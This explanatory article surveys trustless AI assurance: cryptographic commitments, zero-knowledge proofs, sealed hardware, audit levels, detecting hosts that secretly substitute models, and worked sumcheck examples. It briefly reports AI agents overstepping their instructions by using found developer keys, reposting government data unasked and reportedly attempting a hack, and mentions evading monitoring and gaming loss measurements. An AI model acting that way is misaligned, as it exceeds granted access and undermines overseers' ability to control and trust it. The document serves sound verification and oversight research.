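# Trustless AI assurance: what the experiments show and why the need is growing

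## What it means to check an AI system without trusting its maker

Trustless AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system without relying on the word of the company that built or runs it. A claim might be about which model answered a question, what score a model got on a test, or what data it was trained on. The methods come mostly from cryptography and computer security. They include mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly, processors with sealed areas that their owners cannot look into, repeat runs of the same computation, and physical measurements of the machines. Most of these methods are still research prototypes.

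Suppose a hospital buys access to a diagnostic model that runs on a cloud company's machines. The hospital sends it scans and notes, and an auditor has tested it and reported that it performs well. Before the hospital can rely on an answer, it has to trust the developer to provide the same model the auditor tested, the auditor to have run sound tests and reported the results honestly, and the cloud company's staff not to have altered the model or read the patients' records. If the cloud company offers sealed hardware as a safeguard against its own staff, the hospital also has to trust the chip maker.

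The developer's statement is hard to check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists substitutions a provider could make without telling customers: a smaller model when traffic is heavy, a copy of the model with its numbers rounded more coarsely, a shorter reasoning budget, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question. Each saves the provider money, and customers cannot detect it from the text of the answers if it happens only some of the time. Red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, cover only known threat patterns, and according to *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), they cannot establish that the served model is the expected version.

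An auditor's report does not solve this problem either. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of assurance services in the UK as unclear and cites auditors' complaints that they get too little information about the systems they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of leading AI companies into four levels. At the lowest, described there as the peak of current practice, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They confirm that the model they examined is the one in service only at the second level and above. A first-level report therefore gives a hospital some information about a model but does not confirm that the service the hospital pays for uses that model.

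Assurance here means evidence that lets someone outside a project rely on a claim about an AI system. The prover makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the verifier checks the evidence. An ordinary auditor is a trusted third party, so both sides must believe it, and the developer must show the auditor its secrets. A trustless method is designed so that the verifier does not have to believe the prover.

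Every method shifts trust rather than removing it, so the word "trustless" is an overstatement. The hospital may stop depending on the developer and start depending on a chip maker, or on a piece of mathematics and the programmers who turned it into software. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write of their highest level, which would use cryptographic logs and hardware inspections, that "No verification regime provides absolute guarantees". The benefit is being able to choose whom to depend on. A chip maker with thousands of customers has less to gain from a false statement about one diagnostic model than the firm that sells the model.

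### The basic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or all the weights of a large model (the learned numbers that distinguish it from other models of the same design). Changing a single weight gives an entirely different fingerprint. Some files must share a fingerprint because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so the function's security depends on nobody being able to find two files that do.

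A commitment uses a fingerprint to fix something without revealing it. The developer takes the weights *w*, adds a random string *r*, and publishes *c* = H(*w*, *r*), where H is the hash function. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) names the two properties that make this useful. The commitment is hiding, meaning that *c* reveals nothing about *w*, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later pass off different weights as the ones used to produce *c*. Hiding requires the random string because, without it, anyone who suspected which file was committed could hash that file and compare the fingerprints. In the hospital's case, the auditor would record *c* for the model it tested, and all later evidence would refer back to *c*.

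A Merkle tree lets a prover commit to many items with a single hash. The prover cuts the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. To show later that a block was in the data, the prover reveals the block and the neighbouring hash at each step up to the root. The verifier recomputes the path and compares the result with the published root. For a million blocks, the path has about 20 steps. This makes spot checks practical. A provider can commit to a year of logged answers, and a verifier can then pick a few hundred at random to inspect.

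A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and conveys nothing else. A card trick gives the idea. Someone draws a card from an ordinary pack of 52, keeps it face down, and wants to prove that it is red. She goes through the other 51 cards and lays out 26 black ones. A pack has only 26 black cards, so the hidden one must be red, and the onlooker still cannot tell a heart from a diamond. Balan and colleagues give three requirements for such a proof:

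- Completeness: an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Anyone holding a red card can lay out the 26 black ones.
- Soundness: no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement. Someone holding a black card has only 25 others to show.
- Zero knowledge: the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

For computations, soundness is probabilistic. In a simple protocol, the verifier sends a random challenge that a cheater can answer correctly half the time. The chance that a cheater passes 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and more rounds can make it arbitrarily small.

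*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how to apply this to a neural network. The prover first rewrites the network's arithmetic as a long list of equations over a finite set of numbers, such as the integers modulo a prime. It then shows that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations. Given a published commitment *c*, a question *x* and an answer *y*, the prover shows that it knows weights *w* and a string *r* such that *c* = H(*w*, *r*) and *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*), where *f* is the model's computation. The hospital sees *c*, *x* and *y* but not *w*. A zkSNARK is a short version of such a proof that needs no back-and-forth, so a regulator or a court could check the same proof years later. Checking takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing the proof takes much more computation, which the paper treats as the main obstacle to the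 approach.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that gets its evidence from hardware. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, single out two properties. Isolation prevents the operating system and other software on the machine from reading or changing what runs inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check a signed statement of which code is running there. The chip hashes the code as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The hospital then compares that hash with the one the auditor approved. The slowdown is small because the model runs as ordinary code, without being rewritten as equations.

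The simplest tool is recomputation, in which someone runs the same model on the same input again and compares the results. They need the weights, the full input including any hidden instructions, and the random numbers the provider used to choose words. Song points out that a customer of a closed model never has these, so the hospital would need another party to do the rerun. Honest runs can also produce different results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting held that May by the research groups FAR.AI and Center for AI Safety, gives one reason: a graphics processor that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different sum. The same account describes sensors that record a data centre's power draw or other physical traces. These measurements are coarse and noisy, which is useful when the parties fear leaking secrets to each other.

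### What each method still asks the checker to trust

The table sets these methods beside two familiar alternatives, a receipt signed by the provider and an auditor's report.

| Method | Whom the checker can stop believing | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | Anyone who might alter the answer on its way | The provider, entirely |
| Auditor's report | The developer, on points the auditor checked directly | The auditor's skill and honesty, and whatever it took from the developer |
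| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer and the host, about the computation proved | The cryptographic assumptions, the proof software, the choice of statement |
| TEE with remote attestation | The host's other software and remote administrators | The chip maker and its keys, the chip's design, the guarding of the machine, the code inside |
| Recomputation | The original provider | Whoever does the rerun, and the record of inputs |
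| Physical sensors | The data centre's own reports | The sensors, their placement, the reading of noisy signals |

The TEE row is the longest because TEEs depend on both physical security and an honest chip maker. Allen and colleagues stress that chip makers design TEEs to resist attacks by software, not by someone with physical access to the machine. Newer server chips gave up some memory protection to support more memory, and the TEE.Fail attack exploits this change by tapping the wires between processor and memory. The hospital had hoped it would not need to trust the cloud host, but it must still trust the host to keep attackers away from the machines. It must also trust the chip maker, because nothing in the design would stop a manufacturer from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake TEE.

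Zero-knowledge proofs require less trust because their soundness does not depend on who owns the hardware. This is their main attraction, but they still rely on other assumptions. Some proof systems need a setup step in which a trusted party, or a group working jointly, generates public data, and anyone who corrupts that step can undermine the proofs. Others would fail against a large quantum computer. *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a prover for language models, states that its own system has this weakness. The US standards body NIST was still receiving preliminary submissions on zero-knowledge proofs in 2026, so buyers have no finished official standard to cite.

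*NanoZK*'s comparison of methods also shows that the proof hides the developer's weights from the verifier but does not hide the verifier's question from the provider. A hospital that included patients' records in its questions would still expose them to the provider. A TEE partially protects those records, so a careful buyer might want both a proof and a TEE.

A valid proof certifies only the equations that the prover wrote down, so somebody also has to check that those equations describe the service on sale. Song raises this objection to FlashProve, an efficient earlier prover. FlashProve's proofs cover a whole-number approximation of the model, but the provider serves the original, and the two can diverge on long texts.

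### Three kinds of claim

The idea of sorting claims by how well outsiders can check them goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true. It proposes audits, software records and secure hardware as ways to support such claims, and warns that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

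The easiest claims to check are that a computation took place as stated. Allen and colleagues express such claims as Output = Program(Input). For example, a developer might claim that a diagnosis came from running the committed weights on a particular scan. Proofs, TEEs and recomputation all address such claims directly.

Other claims concern a model's measured properties, for instance that it finds 94 per cent of the tumours in a set of 5,000 scans. Part of checking such a claim is again a computation. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor commits to the scans, the model runs, and a program counts the tumours found. Attestable Audits runs the test inside a TEE so that outsiders can confirm which model was tested and under what conditions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) starts from this design. ZkAudit uses zero-knowledge proofs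 to link a model to the data it was trained on. These tools cannot show whether the 5,000 scans resemble those of a particular hospital's patients, or whether the radiologists labelled them correctly. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit in systems that fetch data from the web, where the evidence can show that a report of rain in New York came from a certain site but not that it is raining there.

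A claim that a system is safe is broader still. Whether the diagnostic model is safe depends on which patients it sees, how doctors react when it is wrong, who can tamper with it, and what the developer does after an incident. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which covers any measurement or analysis of a system and the organisation around it. They argue that risk arises from digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, so they would have auditors interview staff even at the level where cryptographic evidence is strongest. The tools can support parts of a safety argument, such as the claim that the tested model is the one in use, but they can't supply the whole argument, because a proof that a model ran as specified is valid even if the model is bad.

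### A scale of readiness

Published results in this field range from diagrams to products. A scale with four steps keeps them apart:

- Proposal: someone has described a design, and no working version of the whole exists.
- Laboratory prototype: the designers have run it and measured it, usually playing both prover and verifier themselves.
- Pilot with an outside party: an organisation with its own stake in the answer has used it on a real system.
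- Routine use: people rely on it in ordinary business, without the designers at hand.

A fully checkable pipeline would have evidence linking the raw data to the training, the test and the final answer. When Balan and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, this was still a proposal, and they knew of no team that had built one. Xia and colleagues review provers for large language models. Most of these are laboratory prototypes, and the reported speeds come from the designers' own tests on different machines.

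Each rating applies to a method used to check a particular claim. Ethereum projects routinely use short proofs of the same family to compress batches of transactions, but that does not make proofs about a large language model routine. Several companies sell AI services that run inside TEEs, mainly to keep customers' data from the host, which is little evidence that anyone has attested an audit. The AViD account describes many of the approaches as not yet ready to deploy at scale. It also records a public commitment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to build a prototype of provable inference, which is evidence that a given answer came from a given set of weights. This commitment counts as a proposal until the prototype runs. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues gave late 2027 as a possible date for their highest level of audit, provided that significant investment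 began soon.

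## Deciding when an ordinary audit is not enough

Stronger evidence costs money, and for many uses of AI a signed receipt or an auditor's report is enough. The argument that the need for trustless checks is growing rests on three independent changes. AI services are getting more complex, so an auditor is more likely to miss a false claim. Models are getting more valuable, so a company has more to gain from making a false claim. People are letting AI systems make more important decisions, so a false claim does more damage.

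A simple rule shows how they combine. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *L* the loss if someone relies on it when it is false, and *d* the probability that a check exposes the falsehood in time. The check avoids an expected loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, and it is worth buying when that exceeds its cost. A buyer who already has an audit should count only the improvement. If the audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*₁ and a stronger check does so with probability *d*₂, the stronger check pays when

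*p* × (*d*₂ − *d*₁) × *L* > extra cost

Complexity lowers *d*₁, the value of the models raises *p*, and weightier decisions raise *L*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the hospital's host swaps the audited diagnostic model for a cheaper one, and that an unnoticed swap would cost the hospital £5 million in missed tumours and legal claims. The audit would catch 30 per cent of swaps in time, and continuous attestation 90 per cent. Compared with the audit, attestation would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.6 × £5 million, or £60,000 a year, so the hospital should buy it if it costs an extra £40,000 a year. A clinic that uses the same model to draft appointment letters, with £50,000 at stake, should not buy it at that price, because it would reduce the expected loss by only £600 a year.

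In practice, *p* is the hardest number to estimate. It also depends on the check, because a host that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. The rule does not count that benefit.

### Complexity and substituted models

A customer who asks an AI service a question may be dealing with several models. A router may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The company may run compressed copies alongside versions fine-tuned (trained further) for particular purposes. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) may pass parts of its task to other agents.

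In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can be right about one part of an AI system and wrong about the company as a whole. The company may have riskier models than the flagship the auditor saw, such as internal research versions. Hidden instructions, filters, tools and routing rules may change after the audit while the weights stay the same. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when an agent uses it to carry out many steps. The company may also protect its public product well but its weights poorly, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without any of the safeguards.

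The models themselves are also getting harder to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which evaluates advanced models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

The most direct evidence on complexity concerns hosts that serve a different model from the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller models, quantised copies (with coarsely rounded weights), fine-tuned variants and models from another family as possible substitutes. A host may swap models deliberately or by mistake.

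In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends questions) that offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers followed a different statistical distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had published. The test could not show why, because a host that had quantised the model, fine-tuned it or added a hidden watermark to its text could fail in the same way as one that had swapped it for another model.

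Gao and colleagues' approach compares the host's answers with answers from a genuine copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) builds on it and addresses two ways a host could avoid detection. First, the host could replace only some of the answers, so the paper measures how well several tests detect a quantised copy of Google's Gemma 2 model as its share of the answers grows. Second, if an auditor sends unusual questions, a dishonest host could recognise them and route them to the genuine model. The paper covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run for comparison. Customers of a closed model can't make this comparison because they have no copy of the model.

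*API-TAIL* (2026) studies the hardest version of the problem, in which each answer has a small chance of being replaced by the host. Honest hosts also run the same model in different ways, and a test must not flag those differences as cheating. The paper therefore requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent for every honest host in its evaluation, and this must hold in at least 16 of 20 recalibrations.

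If 20 hosts in every 1,000 substituted models, as in the illustration above, a test at the 10 per cent ceiling could still wrongly flag 98 of the 980 honest ones. Honest hosts would then make up more than four-fifths of those flagged, even if the test caught every cheat. An auditor can use outside statistical tests to decide where to look, but a customer could not safely cancel a contract based on one.

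### Value and self-reporting

Misreporting is profitable when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A host that answers a tenth of its questions with a cheaper model saves a tenth of the difference in cost, and the saving grows with the size of the business. Brundage and colleagues write that developers have a conflict of interest, because the company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release also earns money by releasing it. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also expect careful developers to be at a disadvantage where buyers cannot check safety claims, because a less careful rival can make the same claims for less money.

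This shows that companies have a motive to misreport. It does not show how often they do, so for developers *p* remains a guess.

Several laws depend on what developers report about themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. Under both laws the developer writes the framework and files the report, although California also protects whistleblowers. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison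 Foerster.

Regulators also use the amount of training computation, as counted by the developer, to decide which models need closer attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

An honest count of training operations may still miss the models that matter. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on such counts assume developers make better models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers were already turning to other methods. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶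 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. A 10²⁶ threshold applied to each model separately would miss them even if a cryptographic proof backed every count.

### Stakes and agents that act

An agent's mistake can take effect at once, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until a person relies on it. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes two cases. In one, agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data. In the other, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it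 elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

Neither case appears to have exposed non-public information. OpenAI still thought them serious enough to warn the agencies, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. This was the second pause in three months. The first, in July, followed a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

These incidents support the claim that *L* is rising, because an agent with access to outside systems can do more damage than a model that only writes text. They are weaker evidence of a need for proofs about which model is running, since the declared model itself misbehaved and every such proof could still have been valid. A record of the agents' actions that OpenAI could not later alter would have been more useful to an investigator.

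Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, and OpenAI had not confirmed this. A signed log linking each request to the company whose agent made it could have settled whether the agents were OpenAI's. The need for records also arises in less dramatic cases. An applicant turned down by an automated grant system, for example, has reason to ask which rules it applied.

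### Limits that rivals would have to believe

AI companies now propose to limit one another's progress, which requires them to believe one another's reports. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

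OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability *p*ᵢ to each of the text's *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −log *p*ᵢ over the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure in November and published the company's own scores.

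Rivals cannot check those scores because, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports, OpenAI measured them on a collection of its own internal source code. Constantin points out that the proposal also names no one to check that companies obey the limits and sets no penalty for breaking them. A company that stopped at a limit while a rival secretly carried on would fall behind. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

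Publishing more would also reveal more to competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that the scores give them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In principle, the company could instead commit to its weights and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model's loss on an agreed text had not fallen below the limit, without revealing the weights or the exact loss. Rivals would still need some assurance that the company was not hiding a better model.

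Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. His figures, reported by 凤凰网科技, compare OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 for ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

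Kaplan's second objection, which matters more for verification, is that a developer could adjust its training at almost no cost to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A proof of that loss would be sound but would mislead everyone who relied on it. He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees more risk that models will depart from what people intend.

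Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If closed models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov says it is far from certain that they would.

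The alternatives are harder to check. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait before using a new internal model to develop stronger ones. Rivals would then need evidence that a company had not used the model this way on any machine it owned.

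In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to limit the computation that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss actual capabilities research. An inspector would have to establish how much computation a company had used and what it was for. Agreements between states would face the same difficulty.

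### AI Assurance Levels

AVERI, the auditing research institute where Miles Brundage works, published its four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 with researchers from many other organisations. The levels differ mainly in how much dishonesty by the audited company the auditor can rule out. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
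|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable; first pilots done |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
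| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and records, constant monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

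The paper recommends level one as a minimum for frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level-one audits. At the time of publication, the paper described level three as very difficult at best and level four as infeasible.

The important step is from level two to level three. Level-two auditors look for errors and carelessness, and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. From level three upwards, auditors also look for fraud, and the scheme begins to use cryptography, first in records of how the company used its computing power and later in hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs. Even level three would not satisfy someone who believed that the company would take any opportunity to cheat, as one AI company might well believe of another.

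The hospital may not need to go that far. Level-two auditors compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model in service, which could catch a host that replaced the model entirely. This check would be less reliable if the host replaced only one answer in fifty.

### The case for better audits instead

A sceptic can accept all of this and still prefer to spend the money on auditors. Most outside evaluators have only the access that any customer has, and most assessments happen once. Giving auditors more access requires contracts, secure rooms and trained people, but no new mathematics. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems when they tested models before release, and that the developers then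 fixed them. In the decision rule, better audits raise *d*₁, which leaves less for a stronger check to add.

Auditors can also find problems that nobody thought to make a claim about, while a proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down in advance. For example, a security tester may notice two small weaknesses and combine them into a serious attack that nobody had thought to check for.

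Most safety questions do not take the form of a computation, as the diagnostic model showed. To judge risks such as misuse or emotional dependence on chatbots, an auditor needs to know whether managers overrule the safety team, which no proof system can establish from a model's weights.

Complexity can weaken the case for proofs as well as strengthen it. Proofs become more expensive as they cover more computation, and an agent that calls five models and a search engine needs evidence for every step. Changing a filter or a routing rule requires a new commitment and perhaps a new proof program. If a more complex system doubled the loss that a check avoided but tripled the cost of the check, the decision rule would favour the check less than before. Proofs can also give false comfort, because even perfect evidence about a company's flagship model does not cover a riskier model that the company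 runs internally.

The objection about safety questions is correct, so trustless methods can only play a supporting role. The objection about cost holds for full proofs of complex agents, but a buyer can often check less than the whole system. The hospital could ask for a commitment to the settings in use and a check on a random sample of answers. If it is willing to trust the chip maker, it could instead accept sealed hardware, which is much cheaper.

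Better audits are the right first step for most claims, including many of the hospital's. They are weaker when a service changes from day to day or the parties have reason to doubt the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make some of an audit's conclusions misleading within days. They also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as failures of auditors who depended on a few large clients. Even an auditor with access to every record needs to know that nobody has altered them.

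The two approaches can also support each other, since a company may grant access it would otherwise refuse if the evaluation runs on sealed hardware. The paper describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software from the non-profit OpenMined, running in sealed areas of Nvidia processors, so that each side could protect its secrets during an evaluation. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

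The case for a trustless check is strong when the claim can be stated as a computation, the party making it would gain from lying, a false claim would have serious consequences, and an auditor would probably miss it. This is a narrower case than supporters sometimes make, and greater AI capability alone does not meet it. A host's claim about which model it serves can meet all four conditions, at least in uses as serious as diagnosis. A company's claim to have stayed within an agreed limit on AI progress would also meet them, but the companies have not yet agreed on a measure worth proving.

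## Proving which model gave an answer

When a host says which model it serves, it is making a claim about a computation, so mathematics alone can in principle support the claim. With a zkSNARK, the provider commits to the model's weights once and then supplies a short proof with each answer. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, compares this to the cryptographic signatures on e-mails, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. The proof also protects the customer against the company that built and runs the model, which could sign any text but has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof for an answer that its committed model did not give.

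### Turning a model into equations

The provider first commits to the weights in a form that later proofs can use. Provers built on hash functions usually encode the weights with an error-correcting code and put the encoded file in a Merkle tree. The code adds redundancy, so changing one weight changes a large share of the encoded entries. Without it, the verifier, who sees only a few random entries, would almost certainly miss a change to one weight out of billions. If two encoded files differ in half of their entries, the chance that 100 random entries all match is (1/2)¹⁰⁰. The prover also mixes in random numbers so that the entries it opens reveal nothing about the weights.

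Next, the provider rewrites the model in whole-number arithmetic. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits and are rounded after every step. This rounding is awkward to express as equations, so the provider scales the weights and intermediate values up to integers and calculates modulo a large prime. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.7314 becomes 731 and an input of 0.412 becomes 412.

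The product of those two integers is 301,172, and the model has to divide it by 1,000 to return to the original scale. Equations modulo a prime have no rounding operation, so the prover supplies a quotient of 301 and a remainder of 172, which must satisfy 301,172 = 1,000 × 301 + 172. The prover must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 999. Otherwise it could claim a quotient of 300 and a remainder of 1,172, which satisfy the same equation.

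The prover then runs the integer model on the customer's question and records every intermediate value in a trace. The prover commits to the trace as well, and the rest of the proof shows that its values satisfy the model's equations and use the committed weights.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. In the 1970s the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with far fewer multiplications. To check a claim that *AB* = *C*, the verifier picks a random vector *r*, computes *Br*, multiplies that by *A*, and compares the result with *Cr*. This requires three matrix-vector products, each of which takes *n*² multiplications. For *n* = 5,000, the full product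 takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million.

A 2 × 2 case shows how the test works. Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a dishonest prover claims the last entry is 51.

- The verifier draws *r* = (1, 1). Then *Br* = (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) = (41, 93). The claimed matrix gives *Cr* = (41, 94), so the verifier rejects it.
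- If the verifier had drawn *r* = (1, 0), both calculations would have given (19, 43). The false claim would have passed, because the zero in *r* cancels the column that contains the error.

The error in this false claim adds the second entry of *r* to the result, so the claim passes only when that entry is zero. That happens half the time if the verifier draws each entry from 0 and 1, but only once in a million tries if it draws from a million values.

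The same reasoning applies to any error. Let *D* = *C* − *AB*. The claim passes only if *Dr* = 0. If *D* is not zero, some row has a non-zero entry *d*ⱼ. Whatever the other entries of *r* are, exactly one value of *r*ⱼ makes that row's sum zero. Modulo a prime *p*, a false claim therefore passes with probability at most 1/*p*, which is less than one in 10¹⁸ for a prime near 2⁶¹. The verifier must draw *r* after the prover has committed to *C*, because a prover who knew in advance that *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of *C*.

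Freivalds' test requires the verifier to hold all three matrices, one of which contains the provider's secret weights. A zkSNARK avoids this by using two random vectors, *r* and *s*, to reduce the claim further, to one equation between numbers: *rCs* = (*rA*)·(*Bs*). In the example, taking (1, 1) for both vectors gives *rA* = (4, 6) and *Bs* = (11, 15). Their dot product is 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which equals *rCs*, the sum of the four entries of the true *C*.

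A procedure called sumcheck then reduces this sum of products to a single product. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers, *a*(*t*) = 4 + 2*t* and *b*(*t*) = 11 + 4*t*, and sends the verifier their product:

*g*(*t*) = 44 + 38*t* + 8*t*²

The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 44 + 90 = 134. It then picks a random *t*, say 3, computes *g*(3) = 230, and checks that this equals *a*(3) × *b*(3) = 10 × 23. A prover who had claimed a sum of 135 would have had to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of *t*, so if *t* is chosen at random from a huge range, the false one will almost always fail this check.

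With longer vectors, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs one value derived from each matrix, and the prover shows that these values match its commitments. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that Anthropic's FlashProve, the fastest prover discussed below, runs about 2,000 sumchecks for each inference.

So far the verifier has been sending random numbers back to the prover. To remove this exchange, the prover hashes everything it has sent and uses the result as the next random number. It can't choose a convenient number, because any change to its messages changes the hash. This is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A cheating prover could still try many slightly different messages and hope for a lucky hash, so designers make lucky hashes extremely rare. FlashProve aims for 128-bit security, meaning a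 cheating prover should need about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

### Looking up the other functions

*NanoZK* identifies softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), activation functions such as SiLU, and normalisation as the parts of a language model that are hard to translate directly into equations. They contain exponentials and square roots, which a few additions and multiplications cannot reproduce exactly.

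Provers handle these steps with lookup tables. SiLU, for example, turns *x* into *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). An input of 2.00 gives 1.76, so with a scale of 100 the table contains the pair (200, 176). A table covering every 16-bit input has 65,536 rows. The prover shows that each input-output pair in the trace is a row of the table, instead of proving the exponential.

It can do this for millions of pairs at once. The verifier picks random numbers α and β, and the prover compresses each pair (*x*, *y*) into the number β + *x* + α*y*. It then multiplies together the numbers for all the pairs that the model used. Suppose the model used (200, 176) three times and (100, 73) once. The product must equal

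(β + 200 + 176α)³ × (β + 100 + 73α)

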